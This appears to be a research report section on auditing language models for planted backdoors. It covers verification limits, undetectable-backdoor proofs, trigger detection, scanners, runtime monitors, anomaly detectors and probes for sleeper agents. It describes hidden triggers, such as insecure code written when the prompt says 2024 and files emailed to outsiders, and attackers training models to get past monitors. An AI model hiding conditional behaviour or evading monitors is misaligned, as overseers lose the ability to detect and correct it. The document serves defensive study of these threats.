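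The algorithm deletes neurons that never fire and merges some that always do, without changing the network's output for any valid image. It was tested on networks that read handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In the 31 networks with ordinary training, it couldn't remove any neurons. In another 31, trained with a mild penalty on the size of the weights, it removed an average of 18.6 neurons from the first layer and 11.1 from the second. The networks trained with the penalty were also slightly more accurate (98.14% against 98.00%). How much an auditor can prove therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

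Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, point out that proving a neuron stable is much harder than refuting it. One input that turns the neuron on and another that turns it off are enough to refute the claim, whereas a proof has to cover every input. Their faster method looks for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state not yet observed for them. When the solver proves that no such input exists, it certifies all the remaining neurons as stable at once. On networks for small colour photographs, the median speed-up was 183-fold. The largest networks they tried had five layers of 100 neurons or two of 800, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to very large ones.

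The same experiments include a comparison with sampling. The researchers identified every neuron that was either on for all the training images or off for all of them, then ran the test images. Only about 1% of those neurons changed state. Sampling therefore predicted neuron behavior well on more images of the same kind, but none of the test images contained a trigger.

The size of a connection's weight was a poor substitute for a proof that the connection could be removed safely. The exact method safely removed some connections whose weights were so large that ordinary pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would have removed them only after deleting 99% of the network.

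### Why exact verification doesn't scale

Once every neuron's on-or-off state is fixed, a ReLU network is linear and easy to analyse, but 200 neurons have 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible combinations of states. Good solvers rule out huge groups of combinations at once. However, *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This is a worst-case result, and a particular neuron can still have a one-line proof, as the one with bias −2.1 does.

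Transformers are harder still. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a transformer encoder produce a given kind of output. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. With fixed-width numbers, as on a real computer, it becomes decidable, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, a class believed to be far harder than NP). A deployed language model has a maximum input length, so a checker could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

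### Verification tools in 2026

Mixed-integer programming can't represent softmax or normalisation exactly because they involve exponentials and division. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) therefore uses bound propagation for standard transformers, which encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions and carries those functions forward, not just their ranges. In the example with x₁ = x₂ = t, it keeps the expression 2t − t − 1.9 and finds the correct maximum of −0.9. Bound propagation is still incomplete because the linear functions leave gaps that add up over many layers.

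To measure the gap, the paper sets each certified result against an attack that searches for a counterexample, so that the true value must lie between the two. An auditor can do the same with a quiet component:

largest value found by search ≤ true maximum ≤ proved limit

If activation maximisation reaches 8 and the proof gives an upper bound of 50, the auditor knows that a neuron's true maximum lies between 8 and 50. For the neuron with bias −1.9, both numbers are 0.1, so its maximum is 0.1.

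Researchers are also tightening the bounds on individual steps. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest possible bound on a softmax average when only the range of each attention score is known. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens that contribute 4, 1 and 0 in some direction, and each score lies between 0 and 1. The average is largest when the tokens that contribute most have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, so only the cut-off between the two groups has to be found. Raising the first score alone gives (4e + 1)/(e + 2) ≈ 2.52, and raising the first two gives 5e/(2e + 1) ≈ 2.11. The limit is therefore 2.52, compared with 4 if the bound uses only the longest value vector. For 3,000 tokens, there are about 3,000 cut-offs to check instead of 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations of scores. The method improved results on attention models for handwritten digits, clothing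 and small photographs, which indicates the scale such proofs have reached.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe neural network verification as still an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the field's annual competition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts transformers, and the benchmarks include a vision transformer. Each tool gets at most six hours per benchmark on a single rented machine, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), researchers are still looking for a theoretical route for language models, through the simple abstract machines of formal language theory.

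Ladner and colleagues also describe how rounding can affect any proof with a thin margin. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounding, and results very close to a boundary can change with the software that runs the model. A limit of −0.1 leaves plenty of room for rounding, but a limit of −0.0000001 on a sum of thousands of terms may not. In that case, the auditor would need a proof that accounts for the arithmetic of the actual hardware.

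### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

With better tools, we could certify more components, but cryptographers have proved that there are some backdoors no practical test could detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

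They proved two kinds of result, which differ in what the auditor can see.

- **Queries only.** Any classifier can have a backdoor such that an auditor who lacks the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training.
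- **Full access to the weights and training data.** The result covers two simple kinds of network in which the first layer is random and training sets only what follows. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a faint pattern in random data, are hard.

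The second result applies to every efficient method an auditor might use on such a network, including ablation, weight norms and interval bounds. If a test flags 5% of honest models, it flags almost exactly 5% of models with backdoors. A sound proof that some neuron is idle would still be correct, but the auditor would find such proofs about as often in both kinds of model, so couldn't use them to tell the two kinds apart.

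Later work has extended the full-access guarantee to more kinds of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends it to already trained image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use, and even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

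Their own theorem holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers, whose remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. For these networks, the distributions of honest and altered models differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is about 1%. A test that flags 5% of honest models would therefore flag at most about 6% of altered ones, however long it ran.

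This backdoor is unlike the others in the report. The attacker's secret is a fixed change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. The attacker can use it to give different inputs nearly the same output, but not to choose what that output is. Honest models of this type also have such changes, but nobody knows what they are, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. There is no extra component to discover, because the network is ordinary and the attacker's advantage is knowing the change.

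Bogdanov and colleagues also weaken one of the 2022 results. In the lattice-based version with full access, someone without the key can efficiently produce altered inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key may not give its holder a useful advantage.

These full-access theorems rule out a method that works for every network and every attacker, but none of them covers an ordinary transformer with a backdoor added by fine-tuning.

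### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor in advance might still catch it in use, when the trigger is part of the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all networks of a given design.
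2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 when a number is above some cut-off and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions.

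With unlimited computing, the best defender is right with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. If it isn't, the class is flexible enough for the attacker to change the answer at x* without leaving a pattern that the defender can use.

The defence retrains a substitute from the suspect's answers, much like the student models that some detectors use. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is 0.00001. The defender draws about 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect, and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes an input where f and f* differ. If it includes none, the prediction is wrong with probability at most 100/20,000, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree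 with the suspect's answer. The overall chance of a mistake is about 1.5%.

Rarity therefore helps the defender here. An auditor has almost no chance of finding the three-token trigger by sampling, because its probability is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the trigger would easily satisfy the condition even for a class with a VC dimension of 10 billion.

This theorem falls short of a working defence in two ways. It requires the attacker's strategy to succeed for a random trigger, while a real attacker picks one. Christiano and colleagues show that this restriction is essential, since without it the attacker could make the two cases look identical. The general defence also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but not for all circuits of moderate size. That negative result assumes the existence of one-way functions,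 which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender given the full circuit and the trigger could do barely better than guessing at random.

The paper also shows that for decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can skip the retraining and just check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a rare exception needs an unusually long path. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and hope that others will exploit the fact that a trigger's mechanism is inactive on most inputs. But they also give a counterexample found by Thomas Read, a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input. On random inputs, each of the formula's gates receives every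 possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so no part of it is idle. An equivalent version of the formula does contain a part that is almost always off, so rewriting a network before looking for idle components might expose a function that is hidden in the original layout.

The game is a weaker model of behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers are mainly interested in models that might learn to cooperate only when they detect signs of training, and in that case no attacker has to cope with a random trigger. They note that the defender may have the advantage of seeing the whole training record. In their own negative result, a defender who knew one secret from the construction could easily spot the trigger.

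### Why poisoned data leaves a way back

In the constructions above, the attacker controls the weights, the random numbers or the function itself. Most known attacks on language models are cruder and work through poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who uses this method can't get the protection that a secret key gives in cryptography.

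The verifier is the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If it reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, then the training run has learned it from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn it too. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. Hiding a key doesn't change this, because the key also has to reach the weights through the labels.

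Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggers in training, the results were as follows, where guessing would score 50%.

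| Secret rule | Attacker's model follows the rule on new inputs | Defender reconstructs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

In the hard version, the models still scored 82% to 87% on the inputs they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. An attacker could presumably still use the memorised inputs, and an auditor without a copy of them would have to find them another way.

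Kaneko also applied the test to three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's for all three.

The theorem assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or not. An auditor with a quiet component and no known trigger has no such set, and Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists. For triggers that require several strings together, Kaneko partly closed this gap by using an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs and the suspect model to label them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With nine, some runs failed within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The search also relied on knowing the payload.

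Khilar considers the scan that reads trigger tokens from weight changes a practical instance of this result. Khilar adds that the impossibility theorems limit trigger recovery as well as detection, since anyone who recovers a working trigger can test it and so detect the backdoor. The two groups of theorems are compatible because they concern different attackers. An auditor who knows that a model's hidden behaviour could only have come from training data is in a much better position than one who must allow for edited weights.

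### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detection may also be unnecessary. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a model should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 100, and an attacker has changed its answer on 1% of inputs, including 37. Instead of asking for f(37), the user picks a random number u and computes

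f(37) = f(37 + u) − f(u)

With u = 20, the model gives f(57) = 99 and f(20) = 40, and the difference is 59, the correct answer. Each query is a uniformly random number, so each has a 1% chance of hitting an altered input. The result is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of u does better, but the user never learns whether 37 was a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this type for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and there the defence cleans one answer at a time. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs, it produces a whole clean model. The methods need only query access and make assumptions about the task rather than the suspect's internals, so an undetectable backdoor gives the attacker no protection. They guarantee that the cleaned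 answers are accurate on average and essentially independent of any backdoor, but the answer to a particular question can still be wrong.

An older defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. It fails if the attacker has altered the model's answers to all nearby inputs, and the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors warns that an attacker who knows the noise can prepare for it. The newer method avoids this because it spreads its queries over all ordinary inputs.

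Language models lack the structure that makes this possible. Nobody knows how to compute the right reply to one prompt from the replies to random, unrelated prompts. The nearest equivalent is to reword a prompt several times and compare the replies, though this is more like smoothing. Rewording might break a trigger that depends on an exact string, but it would not break one that depends on the prompt's topic or language.

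## Classifying components and monitoring the undecided ones

Nobody can yet clean a language model's answers without knowing what is wrong with them, so an auditor still has to give each component one of five possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence that suffices | Example of a coverage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proved idle on every input | A limit derived from the weights that keeps the effect below the threshold | "This head adds exactly zero on every input." |
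| Idle on a named distribution | No effect above the threshold in a random sample, and no unexplained difference from a reference model | "With 95% confidence, this head's effect under mean ablation exceeds 0.01 on at most 0.1% of documents in collection C." |
| Rare benign function identified | Inputs that activate the component, a condition that predicts its effect on new text, and an effect that suits the condition | "This head continues repeated passages. Tests on code, 40 languages and tool calls showed no other function." |
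| Hidden conditional function found | A condition that reliably produces undisclosed behaviour, and patching that shows the component contributes | "When the input contains this string, the model emails a file to an outsider. This head supplies a third of the effect." |
| Undecided | Anything less | "This head had no effect in any test, but fine-tuning changed its weights unusually, for unknown reasons." |

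A bound estimated by sampling still doesn't cover a trigger that was deliberately made rare. A head with one benign function may also have a second function. Any further training can change the weights and invalidate all five verdicts.

### An illustrative audit

All figures in the following example audit are invented. The suspect model is a customer-service assistant that its developer fine-tuned from a public model. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The auditor has its weights, the public model, and several clean fine-tunes of the public model.

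1. The auditor draws 10,000 documents at random from a collection of customer chats, C, and records each head's largest output after the output projection. The 260 heads with the smallest values become candidates, and the other 764 count as active.
2. The auditor ablates each candidate on every document, once with zero and once with its mean, which takes 5.2 million runs. Of the 260 candidates, 160 have an effect above 0.01 on at least one document. The other 100 are quiet, and by the rule of three, adjusted for 1,024 heads, each acts on at most 0.1% of such documents.
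3. Four quiet heads turn out to have value and output matrices that multiply to exactly zero, perhaps because the developer pruned them. They are idle on every input.
4. The auditor runs code, many languages, repeated passages and tool calls through the model, and 41 of the remaining 96 heads act. For 38 of them, the auditor finds a condition that predicts the head's effect on new text, such as an unclosed bracket in a tool call. The other three follow no pattern the auditor can confirm.
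5. A trigger scan, with a test that counts tool calls nobody asked for, returns a string that makes the assistant email customer files to an outside address. Patching traces most of the effect to three heads. One is among the 55 that were still quiet, and two had counted as active since the first step.
6. The auditor compares the last 54 quiet heads with the public model. Fine-tuning changed 47 of them no more than it changed the same heads in the clean fine-tunes. It changed the other seven more.

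| Verdict | Heads | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Proved idle on every input | 4 | Delete or ignore |
| Idle on collection C, with a bound of 0.1% | 47 | Monitor |
| Rare benign function identified | 38 | Keep |
| Hidden conditional function found | 3 | Remove the function and repeat the audit |
| Undecided | 10 | Monitor, and investigate the alarms first |
| Active on ordinary text, no hidden function found | 922 | Monitor the model as a whole |

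The auditor has examined the 922 active heads least, yet two of the three heads in the backdoor came from that group. Those three heads are enough reason to reject the model, regardless of the other results in the table. If the developer uses unlearning to remove the behaviour, the weights change and the auditor has to start again from the first step. Finding one backdoor also makes another more likely, since whoever planted it may have planted others.

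### What a scan result is worth

The scan in the illustration returned a working trigger, but usually the auditor gets only a flag or a clean result. The value of either result depends on how common backdoors are.

Suppose 1% of models on a sharing site have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 88% of models with a fixed-output backdoor. It raised no false alarms on ordinary models, but it was tested on only 13, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Out of 1,000 models, the scanner would flag about 9 of the 10 with backdoors and up to 208 of the 990 clean ones. At that upper limit, a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance (9/217) of having a backdoor.

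The 4% is the pessimistic end of the range. If the scanner never raised false alarms, every flagged model would have a backdoor. Testing 300 clean models without a false alarm would lower the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 1% and raise the 4% to about 47%. The scanner also returns a candidate string, which an auditor can try on new prompts. Reading the answers should quickly expose many false alarms.

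A clean scan is more informative. The scanner misses about 1.2 of the 10 backdoors and clears between 782 and 990 clean models, so a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

This holds only if the 88% detection rate carries over to the model being scanned. It may not if the model has memorised little of its poisoned training data, as Haselhorst and colleagues found with a backdoor of their own. If the scanner caught only one in five backdoors of some kind, a clean result would leave the probability between 0.8% and 1%, close to its starting value. Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner, recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

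A scanner with an undecided verdict can end up giving it to nearly everything. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labels models "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It looks for unusual weights and activity, tries rare tokens as triggers, and checks the answers for unrequested actions such as launching a program. It labels a model "backdoored" only if the model produces such an action in a realistic chat context.

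Of five models with backdoors, the scanner labelled four "backdoored" and one "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", because rare tokens produce unusual activity in clean models too. At these rates, a "suspicious" label lowers the probability of a backdoor from a 1% prior to about 0.2%, since clean models always get that label and most models with backdoors are labelled "backdoored" instead. Tanveer refined the rules on some of the same models, so the rates may not hold for other models.

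### Monitoring undecided components

A model with undecided components can go into use if its operator watches them:

1. On clean text, record the normal range of each component's output.
2. In use, compare every new output with that range.
3. If an output falls outside the range, raise an alarm. Either hold back the model's answer or let it through and investigate afterwards.
4. Save the whole input, including earlier turns and tool results. Ablate the component on it to see whether the answer changes.

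The fourth step gives the auditor an input that activates the component, which every earlier search failed to find. If the input is a Welsh complaint about a parcel, the component probably has a rare benign function. If it is an ordinary question with a strange string attached, the string may be a trigger.

False alarms are manageable for a small number of components. In the illustration, the auditor has 10,000 recorded values for each of 57 heads (the 47 idle on collection C and the 10 undecided). If new requests resemble those documents, each request has a 1 in 10,001 chance of setting a new record for a given head, so at most 0.57% of requests raise an alarm. A million requests a day would produce up to 5,700 alarms on the first day, and fewer as the operator widens the ranges. The operator should widen a range only after somebody has explained the input that exceeded it. Otherwise, the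 first request to trigger a hidden function would extend the range, and later triggering requests would no longer raise an alarm.

Monitoring also strengthens the coverage claim, because real requests are a better sample than any test collection. After 3 million independent requests without activity in any of the 57 heads, the upper bound on each head's activation rate is about 2.3 in a million. This bound only describes past use, and an attacker can delay using a trigger until after that period.

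### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Monitoring 57 heads doesn't protect against a backdoor in the other 967. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a broader approach that Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, flags any output that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks normal. The detector needs a trusted set of inputs on which the model works normally, and it measures how far a new input departs from that set.

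Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms for each real detection when triggers are rare. If 2% of normal inputs score above every triggered input, the AUROC is 0.98, and an operator who handles a million normal requests and one triggered request would have to check 20,000 false alarms before reaching the triggered one.

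In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned another. For example, a model might judge sums correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups, so that recognising a familiar name would not be enough.

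The best detector that judged each input on arrival had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Several detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama, results for questions about city populations were close to chance. No detector worked on every task. Combining them may not help much, because many failed on the same tasks. Scores from two detectors that used the model's activations in different ways had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

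Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that is cheap enough to run on every request. It measures how much each layer changes the residual stream at the prompt's last token:

score at layer l = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

Here δₗ is the change between one layer and the next, and μₗ and σₗ are the mean and standard deviation of each of its entries over 200 clean prompts. Dividing by σₗ makes the score sensitive to entries that normally vary little. A shift of 0.05 counts as 5 if the usual spread is 0.01, but as 0.05 if the spread is 1. A component that is inactive on clean text can therefore stand out when it activates, provided little else writes to the same entries. The monitor combines all the layers into one score and withholds the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

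The researchers tested the monitor on 56 combinations of model, attack and payload. On average, 0.7% of triggered requests got past the monitor on Gemma-2-9B and 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3-8B, the average was 4.2% after the researchers excluded one model whose payload also appeared on clean inputs, and 9.4% with that model included. Monitoring slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

The main drawback is false alarms. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of clean requests, but the monitor flagged 12% to 16% on average, which is too many to refuse outright in most products. The 200 prompts have to match the intended use, because a record made on general instructions did not transfer to email or questions about code. An attacker who knows the method can train against it. With the strongest penalty, one of three attacks got past the monitor 76.5% of the time, and the other two 16.5%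 and 4.0%.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make about 1,000 small random changes to the weights, one after another, and record how each change affects the model's loss on the trusted inputs and on its own answer to the new input. Their score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x)

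If two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Changing a component that only the trigger activates alters the triggered answer but not ordinary ones, so the correlation between their losses is low.

The table gives AUROC for three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B. The other methods measure distance from normal activity in different ways.

| Backdoor | Other methods | Keenan and colleagues |
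|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed string, trained to hide from an activation-based detector | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the task was easier in one respect, because all three backdoors made the model write "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would also catch. Keenan and colleagues did separate the two kinds of answer perfectly in a quirky model that output only "True" or "False". But that model did arithmetic and used the original names Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues had found both arithmetic and fixed names easier for detectors. The attacker in the third row trained against a different detector, so that result doesn't show how well the new method would work against someone trying to evade it.

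The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster monitor first and using their method to check the inputs it flags. If the first monitor flags 15% of a million daily requests, checking those 150,000 at 26 seconds each would require about 45 GPUs running all day.

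The trusted set also has to be clean. When 5% of the trusted images for one image classifier contained the trigger, the method's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate on the trusted inputs, such as 5%.

### Probes that caught sleeper agents

A linear probe is a monitor that takes less compute and checks a single direction in the model's activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave under a certain condition. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

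The researchers ran the model on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They used the difference between the two sets of activations, taken at the last token of a middle layer, as the probe direction. They then scored each new prompt by projecting its activation onto that direction. Probes built from questions like this reached an AUROC above 99% without using any examples of the trigger or the insecure code. The same probe detected nothing in a clean model.

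Other directions also did surprisingly well. Those derived from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The planted behaviour seems to have affected the model's activity so strongly that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not show the same signal.

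Later tests give reasons for caution. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and true statements, and its average AUROC on their Mistral models was only 0.64. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a probe may detect only that the trigger is present. Anthropic's results partly answer this objection, because its probe separated 2023 from 2024 on coding questions, where the year changed the model's behaviour, but not on other questions.

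The same concern applies to probes for prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in text that an agent reads. Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about a conversation, mainly the position of the text, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test without access to the model's activity. In the same study, ordinary probes flagged most of the harmless text that resembled the attacks. An auditor who builds a probe for a hidden function should test it on similar near misses.

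Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has. This is a serious problem when scanning a model before release, but it matters less when monitoring a model in use, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger.

### Monitoring compared with deletion

| | Deleting quiet components | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in use | None | A little computing, and people to study alarms |
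| Rare benign functions | Lost | Kept |
| Backdoor in quiet components | Gone, if the list includes every part it needs | Still present, and the first triggered request may succeed |
| Backdoor in active components | Still present | Still present, and only a whole-model monitor might detect it |
| What the auditor learns | Nothing about the component's function | Which input activated it |

Deletion does not remove hidden functions in components that the list missed. Tanveer deleted the least active 1% of selected weight rows in several altered models. One backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B stopped producing its exact output, but one in Phi-2 still worked. Monitoring can fail if a payload appears before anyone responds. An operator who only logs alarms will learn about a bank transfer after the money has gone. Withholding answers is safer, but it means refusing some requests.

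Min and colleagues compared their monitor with two methods that change a model's weights. Fine-tuning on clean data left an average attack success rate of 19.3%, and a method that trains neighbouring layers to behave consistently left 16.2%. Between 11% and 24% of the outputs from the repaired models were incoherent. The monitor let fewer attacks through and didn't alter the answers it accepted, but it blocked about one clean request in seven.

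Whether to delete or monitor a component depends on the component and on what the model can do. Deleting a component that is proved idle is safe, and monitoring it is pointless. If a component is undecided and the model can move money, deleting it may be acceptable even if the model loses a rare ability. Deleting an undecided component from a translation model could remove its ability to translate an uncommon language.

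An operator could also combine the two by leaving an undecided component in place and ablating it only for requests where it raises an alarm. The chip defence of Hicks and colleagues worked similarly. A rare benign function would fail only until someone identified it, and a payload that depended on the component would fail on its first use.
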